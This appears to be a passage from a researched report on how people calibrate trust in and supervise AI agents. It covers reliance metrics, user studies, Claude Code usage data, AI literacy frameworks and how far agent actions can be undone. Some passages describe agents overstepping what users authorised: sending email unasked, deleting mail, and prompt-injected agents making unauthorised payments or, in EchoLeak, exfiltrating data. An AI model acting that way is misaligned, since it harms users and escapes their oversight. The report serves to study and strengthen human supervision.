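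Lee and See also argue that trust should be specific, meaning that people should trust a machine for particular functions rather than as a whole. If the agent files newsletters perfectly for a month, Ruth has good reason to let it continue, but she has learned very little about how it would answer an angry customer.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See speak of misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately, and of disuse when they reject what it can do. Research on AI usually calls these over-reliance and under-reliance. Anyone who knows which of an agent's actions were wrong can calculate both:

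over-reliance = wrong actions accepted ÷ all wrong actions

under-reliance = right actions refused ÷ all right actions

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The table compares four ways of responding to them.

| Response | Wrong actions accepted | Over-reliance | Right actions refused | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 of 90 | 0% | 90 |
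| Refuse ten at random (average result) | 9 of 10 | 90% | 9 of 90 | 10% | 82 |
| Ruth, who refuses 13 that look odd | 6 of 10 | 60% | 9 of 90 | 10% | 85 |
| Refuse everything | 0 of 10 | 0% | 90 of 90 | 100% | 10 |

Accepting everything produces the most correct decisions, but it is the best policy only if accepting a wrong action does as much harm as refusing a correct one. If Ruth loses an hour to each wrong action she accepts and two minutes to each needless refusal, her 13 refusals save four hours and waste 18 minutes.

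Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and 90 of them are correct. A user who refuses ten at random accepts 90%, so their overall trust matches the agent's reliability, but on average they catch only one of the ten mistakes. This user lacks what Lee and See call "resolution", the ability to trust a system more where it is more capable and less where it is less capable.

Ordinary usage data can't show how often people accept an agent's wrong actions (over-reliance) or reject its correct ones (under-reliance), because nobody has marked which actions were wrong, so experimenters plant mistakes. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, had an over-reliance rate of about 86%. Their under-reliance rate is unknown because the company didn't publish how many harmless commands they refused.

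### When a check is worth the time

Even a careful person shouldn't check everything. A check pays if

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Here are three of Ruth's possible checks, with invented but plausible numbers. The expected saving is the left-hand side of the rule.

| Check | Chance of an error | Chance of catching it | Loss avoided | Expected saving | Cost of checking |
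|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an email to the supplier before the agent sends it | 5% | 80% | 60 minutes | 144 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Read the same email afterwards in the sent folder | 5% | 80% | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Open an archived newsletter | 2% | 90% | 1 minute | About 1 second | 10 seconds |

The first check is clearly worthwhile, and the last is a waste of time. The second is still worth doing, but it is less useful than the first because Ruth can only limit the damage once the supplier has the email.

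The chance of catching the error matters as much as the stakes. Adding up a column again won't show that the agent left out a row, so that check saves nothing, even if the spreadsheet is important. If Ruth has stopped paying attention to her prompts, the chance of catching a bad email might fall from 80% to 5%. The expected saving would then be 9 seconds, less than the time it takes to read the message.

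The rule also gives a break-even error rate of about one email in 144 (20 seconds divided by 80% of an hour). Reading the email beforehand saves Ruth time on average if the agent makes mistakes more often than that, so the agent would have to be very accurate before she could reasonably stop checking.

Ruth has two reasons to check more often than the rule suggests. First, she doesn't know the chance of an error at the start and can only learn it by checking, so early checks are useful even when they find no mistakes. Second, the rule uses averages, and some losses are too serious to average, such as the harm from sending a home address to a violent former partner. She should also count losses to other people, such as the supplier's wasted morning.

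### Does taking part improve people's judgement?

To use the rule well, people need some idea of when the agent is likely to be wrong. Companies often try to help by showing users a plan or asking them to approve each step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this involvement makes people's trust more accurate.

The study analysed results from 248 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants were 32 years old on average, and most had some experience with language models, so they were closer to ordinary users than the programmers in many other experiments. Each worked through six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. About half could edit the agent's plan before it started. Separately, about half could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent worked. This made four groups,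 including one that could only watch.

The researchers asked participants to answer yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. They counted the answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a faultless plan or distrusted a flawed one. Three of the agent's six original plans had flaws.

On average, all four groups gave calibrated answers about the plan only 50% or 51% of the time. Someone who trusted every original plan without reading it would also have scored 50%. Approving and correcting individual actions didn't help people judge the outcome either, as each group scored between 64% and 66%.

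The next table gives the results by task. The trust figures are calculated from the published rates and cover the two groups that couldn't edit the plan.

| Task | Original plan | People who trusted it | Success without any user involvement | Success with the user involved throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
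| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights to Amsterdam and back | Correct | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People said they trusted the plan 87% of the time for both the three flawed plans and the three correct ones, so their answers were practically no help in telling which plans were good.

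Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could correct actions did so at least once. In the task of planning a trip to Japan, the agent had a good plan but tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who could correct individual actions fixed this in some cases. In the alarm task, however, people damaged a plan that had been fine. Taking part was also more demanding. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible.

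The measure is strict. Anyone who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated because the plan had a flaw, even though the agent working alone still got the task right 78% of the time. Some flaws were also fairly technical. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial, but people are unlikely to notice it in an errand someone else made up. Ruth knows which meeting she wants to move, so she would probably find the mistake in her own plan more easily.

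The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which failed at things current agents can do, so its success rates are out of date. The findings about users may still hold, since better models also write more convincing plans.

### Trust in one task at a time

Participants in the study by He and colleagues couldn't tell good plans from bad ones, but *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found that people do distinguish between kinds of task. The Virginia Tech study involved 20 undergraduates in computer science, all of whom had used ChatGPT but never OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail. In 45-minute sessions, the students used OpenClaw for five tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

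| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent less with email than with three of the other four tasks, by more than chance would explain, and they wanted to approve its actions more than in all four. Submitting the wrong coursework could do a student more harm than sending a clumsy email, yet the students were content to let the agent look for the coursework file without asking them.

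Pochampally and colleagues think it mattered whether an action was irreversible and visible to other people. It may be simpler to say that the students separated advice from action. The agent only identified the file, and the student would still have handed it in, but the agent sent the email to someone else before the student saw it. The students' preferences fit the checking rule quite well, because reading an email before it goes out avoids the whole loss, while students can take their time checking a recommendation.

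Many of the students were unhappy about the email even though they thought it was good. One wrote that it was risky to let OpenClaw send it unchecked, but that "it did a good job with the information provided". The researchers call this delegation regret, which means regretting that the agent acted at all rather than how well it acted. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted to see it first. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

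The researchers describe sending the email as unauthorised, which is debatable because the task was to write and send an email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it once it was written, but still expected the agent to stop before the last step. Matt Robb, the keyboard seller, made the same assumption about Muse. People seem to hear "write and send this" as "write this and show me", perhaps because a human assistant would often show them an important letter before sending it.

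The study has other weaknesses. The email task had the lowest rating for success, so students may have trusted the agent less there partly because the email was worse. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the email was the first time the agent did something outside the computer. The students also rated how much they wanted the agent to ask for approval just after it had failed to ask. Trust in the email task might have been higher with an agent that showed the draft first.

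### What people say they would do

In surveys, most people want to keep some control. When Pochampally and colleagues screened 64 students for their study, only 6% preferred to delegate fully and 5% preferred to do everything by hand. The largest group, 42%, was comfortable sharing control.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) looks more closely at how such choices relate to trust. The 56 participants came from the Politecnico di Milano, a technical university, and most studied computer science. Each watched seven short videos of everyday activities and saw an AI system's answer to a question about each one, such as what a person did after holding a blanket. They rated their trust in the system and then chose what they would do in a similar task in future.

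| Choice | Number of the 392 trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the AI system and check its output | 230 | 58.7% |
| Reject its help | 114 | 29.1% |
| Delegate fully | 48 | 12.2% |

When participants trusted the system more than they usually did, they were much more willing to delegate. But even in the 64 trials with the highest trust rating, they chose to check in 37 and to delegate fully in 27. They delegated fully at low or middling trust in only three cases.

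Participants also became more willing to delegate during the session. With each further video, the odds that a participant would choose a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% (the true increase could be anywhere from 2% to 45%), but trust ratings showed no such trend. The increase may come from familiarity or tiredness, and the researchers can't tell which. If the increase is real, people can hand over more control without thinking the system has improved.

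Some participants also received the answer as an editable diagram of the objects and actions in the video. These participants were more willing to delegate, but their delegation didn't match their trust any better.

Participants in the study didn't delegate anything, and those who promised to check a future answer never had to do it. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge this and propose recording "delegation traces" next, which would show how much of a real task people hand over, what they inspect afterwards, and whether they take back control if something goes wrong.

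People report less checking when asked about their own work. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a worldwide survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on the output of language models without verifying it. The two groups are too different to compare directly, but the contrast would make sense if people readily say they will check output and then skip it because checking is tedious.

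### What people do with experience

In Claude Code usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

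Six months later, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. The share who had written their own rules to let commands through was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

These figures cover the period before auto mode became the default, so someone who never sees a prompt today may not have chosen to give up control.

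### Carelessness or sensible adjustment

The records could mean that people get bored with prompts and stop looking, or that they learn the tool is reliable and save their attention for the moments that need it.

In February, Anthropic described experienced users as letting the agent work and stepping in if something went wrong. In August, while announcing auto mode as the default, it leaned towards a different explanation. It took the high approval rate and the broad rules as signs that many users approve prompts by reflex, a reading that also supported its case for auto mode.

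The February report contains some evidence that people adjust sensibly, supervising a tool less as it improves. Among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Some new users may also have wanted fewer prompts from the start and taken a while to find the setting.

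Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that people who delegate more tend to know more about the task. The company had an AI model rate the user's expertise in the subject of each of about 400,000 sessions. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if the task was to check accounts and she knew exactly which rules applied.

| | Novices | Experts |
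|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent took per message from the user | About 5 | About 12 |
| Text the agent produced per message | About 600 words | About 3,200 words |
| Sessions that ran into trouble but still ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |

An agent can work unsupervised for a long time after a precise instruction from someone who knows what a good result looks like. However, the same model rated both expertise and success from the session text, so a user who sounded confident may have scored well on both. Knowing a subject is also different from having used the agent for a long time.

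The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of closer attention than it first appears. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad action instead of interrupting. Once that user turns off the approval prompts, interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent, so interruptions should increase even if the user pays no more attention than before. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, and may have been more willing than others to delegate on their first day.

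Other findings are more consistent with carelessness. The more prompts Anthropic's testers had answered, the fewer dangerous commands they caught, even though the agent had not become any safer. In He and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of automated assistants trusted the agent more but were slightly worse at judging whether it had succeeded. The longest uninterrupted turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened steadily, without jumping when better models came out, which suggests that growing trust or more ambitious projects contributed, as well as better performance.

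Many Claude Code users wrote rules that let almost any command through, which is the best argument that they weren't just adjusting sensibly. Someone who had learned where the agent was reliable would relax the prompts for those actions and keep the others, much as the Virginia Tech students wanted to. The product's design may be partly responsible, because one broad rule is less work than twenty narrow ones. The same users are probably both adjusting sensibly, by no longer approving harmless commands one at a time, and going too far, by removing the prompts for dangerous commands as well.

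Researchers could separate the two by planting the same mistakes in the work agents do for new and experienced users, then calculating over-reliance for each group. If experienced users see fewer prompts but catch at least as many serious mistakes, they have adjusted sensibly. Anthropic's usage records can't show this because they don't contain mistakes that nobody noticed.

How much experience Ruth needs before she trusts the agent depends on the action. Suppose she reads 30 of its emails and finds no mistakes. An agent that got one email in ten wrong would still get 30 in a row right about 4% of the time, so she can be fairly sure that hers does better than that. Reading the emails is no longer worthwhile once the agent gets fewer than one in 144 wrong, and to be about as sure of that, she would have to read around 430 without finding a mistake. At 20 emails a week, that takes five months,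 and the company may well have changed the agent by then. She could reasonably stop checking newsletters after a week or two but still be reading the emails months later. Emails that she sent without reading don't count towards the 430, even if nobody complained.

### After a visible failure

Noticing a mistake could stop people from trusting a tool too much, but it could also put them off a useful one. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that chatbots sometimes produce. About two-thirds of those who used chatbots had come across one. When asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor drop and 31% a significant loss.

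Some participants reported "no change" in trust because they had been sceptical from the start, so a false answer only confirmed what they expected. Others adapted their trust to the situation. One reported trusting the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong" and about 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. Only 11% described consciously adjusting their trust like this.

Some people who lost trust had never heard of hallucinations before the survey showed them an example. One said that every answer an AI system had ever given now seemed doubtful. That is a large reaction to one example, but understandable from someone who had been using the tool without knowing its best-known fault.

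The survey measured what people remembered and felt, not what they did next. A false statement in a chat is also easier to take back than a sent email. The programming experiment in an earlier section provides a little evidence about behaviour. People caught more hidden defects when the defects came straight after an obvious failure than when a correct task came in between. The groups were small, but if the effect is real and fades that quickly, Ruth won't stay careful for long after one embarrassing email.

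How much a failure should change a user's trust in an agent depends on what failed. If the agent misses a newsletter, she has learned something about how it sorts mail, but she should treat the emails it writes as before. If it invents a delivery date in a message to a customer, she has reason to read every message that contains a promise. Users didn't notice most of the mistakes in the last few sections at the time, so they couldn't learn from them, and a user who checks nothing will tend to think that the agent is getting better.

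### Friendly mascots

Meta gave Muse a mascot named Jolly, a fuzzy, egg-shaped creature. OpenAI's dots look like small puppets, one of them green with googly eyes and a bow tie. Both companies encourage people to give their agent its own name and appearance. Engadget suspects that the companies want agents to look harmless at a time when many people distrust AI.

An agent's appearance may affect how far people trust it. Lee and See note that people respond to technology socially, and a cheerful face may suggest good intentions, which belong to what they call purpose. The face doesn't show how often the agent gets an email right. An animation can also give a false impression of the process. The Engadget writer's agent appears as a cat that puts on headphones and types on a tiny laptop, but she would see the same cat whether the agent was reading the right file or the wrong one.

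No published experiment appears to have tested whether these mascots make people grant more permissions or check less. According to Ryser and colleagues, research on humanlike features in AI more generally has found that they can lead to too much trust or too little, depending on what users expect. A character that seems clever may disappoint people more when it makes a silly mistake.

The public incidents don't show whether a mascot makes people trust an agent more, either. Engadget says the mascot didn't cause the mishaps of Robb and Jason Aten. Its writer enjoys her cat mascot but still gives the agent little access, so at least one person can like the mascot without trusting the agent much. Researchers could easily test the effect by having two groups set up the same agent, one with a mascot and one with a plain text window, then counting the accounts each group connected and the planted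 mistakes each group let through.

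## What literacy programmes teach about supervising agents

Ruth has learned to supervise her agent mostly by using it. In an AI literacy course, she could learn what a standing permission covers, or why she should look in the sent folder, before anything goes wrong. But many of the ideas behind such courses date from when AI systems mainly gave answers, so they focus on judging what a system produces. Someone who uses an agent also has to judge what it does. The newest international framework for schools, from June 2026, includes delegation and oversight, although its exercises mostly involve texts and pictures. It is much less clear whether such lessons make people better supervisors.

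### A definition from before agents

Much of the field starts from Long and Magerko's 2020 definition of AI literacy. Nama (2026), in *Agentic Literacy Debt*, summarises it as the ability to evaluate AI outputs, communicate with AI and use AI as a tool. Someone with these abilities can ask a chatbot for a recipe, notice that it calls for a cup of salt, and leave the salt out.

Nama argues that the definition depends on three assumptions, and that agents break all of them.

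| Assumption | Ruth with a chatbot | Ruth with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user sees the output and can judge it | She reads a suggested email | The agent takes a dozen steps, and she sees few of them |
| The user can reconsider before anything happens | She rewrites the suggestion or discards it | The supplier already has the email |
| The user is the one who acts | She presses "send" | The agent sends the email on her authority |

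One of his examples involves OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail. Attackers hid instructions in public social media posts, and agents that read the posts made cryptocurrency payments their owners hadn't authorised. Another is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract an organisation's confidential data with a single malicious email. A course on checking answers wouldn't have helped the victims, because the attack never showed them an answer.

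The argument is convincing for cases like these, but Nama overstates how completely the assumptions fail. He writes that agents can send messages, transfer money and delete records in milliseconds, and that no user skill can undo any of it. But Ruth can restore a deleted newsletter from the trash, and if her program shows a plan, she can reject it before the agent starts. The assumptions still hold for some actions in some products. A course should therefore teach people to tell which actions they can undo, since someone who believes everything is irreversible will either check everything or give up.

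### Nama's six competences

Nama lists six things that people need to learn when they hand tasks to an agent:

- **Delegation** means understanding what authority one is granting. Matt Robb, the keyboard seller, lacked this.
- **Oversight** means monitoring and limiting what the agent does.
- **Attributing accountability** means knowing who is responsible when an agent causes harm.
- **Awareness of attack** means recognising that someone can manipulate an agent through the material it reads.
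- **Consent** means knowing when an agent is acting instead of a person. In the keyboard sale, it was the buyer who needed this.
- **Calibrated trust** means recognising that people can trust an agent too little as well as too much.

These topics would make a good course outline, but users can act on some more than others. If Ruth understands delegation, she can refuse a permission. Understanding prompt injection won't let her see the hidden sentence in a stranger's email, so it helps only if it leads her to limit what the agent can do after reading the email. Consent depends even less on the owner's education. The man who came for Robb's keyboard had no reason to take a course on agents, and a label on the messages would have told him what he needed to know.

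Nama calls the six "structurally new competencies", which is true of some more than others. Lee and See wrote about appropriate trust in machines in 2004, and pilots and plant operators have long had to supervise systems that act. But millions of people may now need these skills for their email, without the training a pilot gets.

The paper is conceptual and contains no original data. Nama describes his evidence from healthcare, fraud and unequal internet access as illustrative. The fraud losses he cites, for example, cover all fraud, whether or not an agent was involved. He mentions an affiliation with Amazon but wrote in a personal capacity.

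His title compares the shortage of knowledge to a debt that grows with interest. Companies incur it by releasing agents without teaching people to supervise them, and users pay for it when something goes wrong. Nama describes three ways it could grow:

1. People get used to granting permissions without looking, which makes the next grant easier.
2. Each new agent interacts with the ones already in use, so the whole becomes harder to oversee.
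3. Organisations that skip training once build no capacity to provide it later.

The habits of experienced Claude Code users give some support to the first, though some of these users may have been adjusting sensibly. The other two are plausible predictions.

Part of Nama's case against the companies doesn't fit the products in earlier sections. He writes that people typically connect an agent through a single "Allow" button, with no finer choices and no visible way to revoke access, but Muse and ChatGPT offer both. He also writes that agents by default take irreversible actions before reporting them, but Muse's initial settings require approval for emails. Robb was offered finer choices and still misunderstood what he was granting, which suggests that users need an explanation of the choices as much as the choices themselves.

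### The OECD and EU framework for schools

Nama claims that the field's main instruments leave out his competences in delegation, oversight and accountability "for autonomous agent action". He names UNESCO's 2024 framework for students, a proposal called the AI Literacy Heptagon, and MAILS, a questionnaire for measuring AI literacy. Because his claim is limited to autonomous agents, a framework could teach accountability for the use of AI in general and still count as omitting this competence.

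His list doesn't include *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), a framework for primary and secondary schools from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union. They released a draft in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026. In an announcement of the same name, published with the final version, Rowe (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented on the draft. The framework contains 19 competences in four domains: Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with a classroom exercise for each.

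Delegation and oversight both appear in the introduction to Manage AI. The table compares the framework's closest wording with Nama's six competences. The last column lists what a person with an email agent would still have to learn.

| Nama's competence | Closest wording in the framework | What is missing for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | "carefully consider how work is delegated from humans to AI tools" | What a permission covers and how long it lasts |
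| Oversight | "establish checkpoints based on human and AI roles" | How to stop an agent, and where to check its actions |
| Attributing accountability | "make decisions about AI use that support accountability, learning and fairness" | Who answers for an email the agent sent |
| Awareness of attack | Pupils look for signs that a chatbot is "designed to persuade, rather than inform" | That a stranger's message can redirect the agent |
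| Consent | "identify where different types of AI are present in their everyday lives" | How to tell whether a message came from a person or an agent |
| Calibrated trust | "justify decisions to accept, revise or reject" AI outputs | How to decide about an action before seeing its result |

In this framework, Nama's claim doesn't hold for the general ideas of delegation and oversight. It holds fully for awareness of attack, because the 19 competences and their exercises don't cover prompt injection or the permissions that connect an agent to an account. Whether it holds for the remaining rows depends on how much of the general skill people can transfer to agents by themselves.

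To practise setting checkpoints, pupils design a campaign on a local issue such as food waste. They use AI to generate slogans or pictures, stop to compare them with the campaign's goals, and change who does what if the material is misleading. This is good practice in stopping to check, but pupils would have to adapt the skill considerably to supervise agents. In the exercise, nobody outside the classroom receives a bad slogan until a pupil decides to use it.

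An exercise on self-driving cars comes closer to supervising an agent, because the AI system acts and its actions have consequences. Pupils watch short videos of the cars in different situations and discuss when human judgement should override the system, but they never have to decide within a few seconds whether to take over.

Two other exercises would be useful for the products in earlier sections. In one, a classmate plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed criteria, and the class sees what happens when a picture doesn't match any of them. Ruth's heating rule failed in the same way when her mother stayed at home without a phone. In the other, older pupils examine how character names and overly agreeable responses might increase engagement with a chatbot. They could ask the same questions about Muse's fuzzy mascot.

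The framework's account of how AI works could also cover agents. The German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), states that AI systems have different degrees of autonomy and that their outputs can affect physical or virtual environments. However, its introduction gives only two examples of types of AI, generative systems that create content and predictive systems that recommend or filter it. A pupil who learned these two would probably classify an email agent as generative because it writes messages, and might overlook that it also sends them.

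Lessons on privacy have a similar gap. Pupils learn to consider what information they should share with an AI system, which works well when they share it by typing into a chat. Ruth types almost nothing about her bank to her agent, but she shares her bank's letters with it by connecting her mailbox.

The framework isn't binding, and schools may adapt it. It will contribute to the 2029 round of PISA, the OECD's international comparison of pupils, which will test media and AI literacy for the first time. That test covers how well pupils can navigate digital media critically, so even good results wouldn't show whether 15-year-olds can supervise an agent.

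Nama doubts that schools can catch up with AI agents. He writes that national curricula typically take five to seven years to update, while agents change within months. The OECD and the EU finalised their draft framework in only 13 months, but schools still have to turn it into lessons. Lessons about particular products, such as OpenAI's short-lived browser, go out of date faster than a lesson on the difference between drafting a message and sending it.

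### Adults, employees and engineers

The European Commission's general framework for digital skills, *DigComp 3.0* (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025), covers adults who left school long ago and integrates AI throughout. *We are all designers now*, an analysis of its contents, counts 362 competence statements and 523 learning outcomes, and describes it as the first European framework to label AI competence across all 21 of its digital competences. Course designers can use these labels to see where AI matters, but an adult can't learn from them what to do when an agent asks for permission to send mail.

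Many adults would need to learn simpler skills before learning to supervise agents. In 2023, only 56% of adults in the EU had basic digital skills, according to the Joint Research Centre's *European Commission updates its digital competence framework DigComp* (2025). A person who has never looked at an app's permissions will find it hard to understand why an agent's permissions are different.

Employees may get training at work, partly because EU law gives organisations a duty concerning their staff's AI literacy, which the next section covers. In a policy brief, the think tank interface calls DigComp and the school framework a strong foundation but argues that workplaces also need a method that bases training on how people use AI, how much responsibility they have and what could go wrong. By that standard, an employee who lets an agent answer customers needs different training from one who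 uses it to summarise reports.

Thinking about supervision is further along in university courses for software engineers. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), which is about professional engineering, complains much as Nama does that AI literacy frameworks "stop short" of teaching people to supervise agents and account for their work. It proposes giving students' agents more autonomy in stages, each time only after the students have shown that they can supervise the agents at the current level.

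Ruth could copy this at home. She might let the agent write drafts for a month, then let it send routine confirmations to existing customers once she has caught a few of its mistakes, and wait longer before letting it contact new suppliers. Most products instead ask her to choose a permission on the day she connects her account, before she has seen the agent make a mistake.

### Whether people who know more supervise better

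Knowing a lot about AI isn't enough to prevent accidents with agents. Summer Yue, Robb and Jason Aten all had such accidents, though they would probably do well on a test of AI literacy. Three cases are too few to show that such knowledge is useless.

The experiments in earlier sections suggest the same thing, though none of them tested a literacy course. Experience with assistants or agents didn't make people better judges of an agent's work in the experiments by He and colleagues or by Dissanayake and colleagues. Programming skill did seem to help in the work by Dissanayake and colleagues.

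*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026), a review of research from 2023 to September 2026, describes a study of students learning to program with AI. Stronger students could ignore the AI system's poor suggestions, while struggling students went further off course, and some of them also came to believe they were more competent than they were. Mahmoud concludes that a fluent answer can be most persuasive to the person who knows least about the subject.

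People therefore seem to catch mistakes mainly through what they know about the task. An AI literacy course can teach Ruth that an agent may invent a delivery date, but she will recognise the invented date because she knows when her supplier delivers. A general course may therefore help her very little if she asks the agent to deal with something unfamiliar, such as an insurance claim.

Self-assessments are a poor way to find out whether a course has worked. MAILS, for example, relies on people's ratings of their own abilities, so a course that makes people more confident without making them better at catching mistakes will still raise their scores. The new display in the Microsoft studies raised confidence in this way. Nama also cites a 2024 review that found no AI literacy scale tested for validity across cultures, so scores from different countries may not be comparable.

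### What practice and training have achieved

Mahmoud reports that students who received structured training in writing prompts did better than students who used AI without it. Writing a clear request is part of supervising an agent, but the result covers only how well students performed, not whether they noticed when the AI system was wrong.

Using AI is no substitute for training either. Mahmoud relays a 2026 meta-analysis by Boolzen and colleagues of studies on how generative AI affects learning in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The average effect was positive by the usual calculation, but about 96% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, and a new study might find harm as well as benefit. Once corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the evidence favoured no overall effect. Much therefore depends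 on how a teacher uses the tool, and a year with an email agent won't necessarily teach Ruth to supervise one.

The best evidence that practice can help is Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, in which participants fixed more hidden defects after seeing their first results. If each defect is treated as a separate observation, the improvement is plausibly between about 2 and 46 percentage points. It may be due to the feedback, practice with the tasks, or both.

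Participants' checks became more relevant during the experiment but not more frequent, which is more informative than the size of the gain. A warning to "always verify AI output" would encourage a habit they already had. They needed to learn that their usual check had missed something, which rarely happens in everyday use because nobody points out the mistakes a user overlooks.

Mahmoud believes that knowing how much to rely on AI should be taught as a skill in its own right. He argues that students need repeated experience with five kinds of output, including correct output. He is writing about software, but his list also applies to email.

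| Kind of output | Example from an email agent | How Ruth could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It confirms Tuesday's delivery, as agreed | A quick look at the order is enough |
| Obviously wrong | It addresses the supplier by a customer's name | She only has to read the first line |
| Subtly wrong | It offers "Friday the 12th" when Friday is the 13th | She has to open a calendar |
| Plausible but wrong in context | It offers the usual discount to a customer who hasn't paid | She has to remember the unpaid invoice |
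| Correct for the wrong reason | It uses the right address but took it from an unverified message | She has to look at the agent's steps |

The correct examples matter because a course that showed only mistakes would teach people to refuse nearly everything, as some players of the browser game did. The case in the last row is the hardest to learn from ordinary use, since the email arrives safely and Ruth has no reason to check how the agent got the address.

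### Before the task or at the moment of decision

A course takes place before the user has a decision to make. Nama suggests adding very short lessons "at the point of risk", in which the product would explain a danger just as the user is about to run into it. He doesn't report a test of this idea, and its advantages over a course aren't obvious.

In two experiments, people were taught a relevant fact shortly before they needed it and mostly failed to use it. The tutorial by He and colleagues covered the limit that the currency plan broke, and Dissanayake and colleagues warned all participants not to rely on the supplied tests alone. Neither study included a group that hadn't received the instruction, so people might have done even worse without it.

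Users don't have to remember an explanation that appears when they make a decision, and it can be specific to that decision. A permission card could have shown Robb that his template contained his home address, which no course could have done. Users also pay attention to the explanation at least the first time they see it, but they may not by the fiftieth. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and there is little reason to think that a safety tip attached to every prompt would work better than the prompts did.

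The moment when an agent asks for permission may be a bad time to teach users about permissions. A person waiting for an agent to answer a buyer wants to finish the sale, and a lesson would delay it. The company that would write the lesson also has a conflict of interest, because it generally benefits if the user says yes.

A course seems better suited to explaining ideas that apply to every product, such as the difference between reading and sending, or why an agent's summary is weak evidence of what it did. The product seems better suited to explaining what a particular permission or action involves. It should do so rarely, when someone grants a standing permission or when an action goes to an outsider for the first time. Ruth would then learn in the course what "always" means and see on the card what it covers in her case.

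No published trial seems to have taught everyday users to supervise an agent and then tested whether they caught more of its mistakes. Such a trial wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive a short course, explanations at the moment of decision, both, or neither. Everyone would then supervise the same email agent for several weeks, with a few harmless mistakes planted among many correct actions. The researchers would measure both kinds of error, because a course that only made people suspicious would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

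Such a trial would need more people than most of the studies so far have had. If untrained people caught 40% of the planted mistakes, trained people caught 60%, and each person met one mistake, the researchers would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to test people again some months later, since Ruth may connect her mailbox in January and not meet her first serious mistake until summer.

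## Undoing an agent's action, and who is responsible for it

Ruth may notice an agent's mistake after a minute or three weeks. If she can still undo it, she loses only some time. Otherwise the loss falls on her, the bank, the shop or the company that made the agent. Most rules for dividing such losses were written for human shoppers, and in late 2026 banks, card networks and regulators were still working out how to apply them to agents.

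### How long each remedy lasts

The table lists actions roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The time limits are the usual ones for personal accounts, and companies sometimes change them.

| Action | Remedy | How long it lasts | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived email | Move it back to the inbox | No limit | A late reply, if nobody saw the message |
| Deleted email | Restore it from the trash | 30 days in Gmail, or until someone empties the trash | The same |
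| Online purchase | Cancel it or send it back | Usually 14 days after delivery for consumers in the UK and the EU; in the United States, mostly whatever the shop allows | Often the return postage |
| WhatsApp message | Delete it for everyone | A little over two days | The recipient may have read it |
| Sent email | "Undo send" | 5 to 30 seconds in Gmail | Anything after that |
| Bank transfer | Ask the bank to recall it | No dependable period | The recipient may have moved the money |
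| Disclosed home address | None | – | People who have the address keep it |

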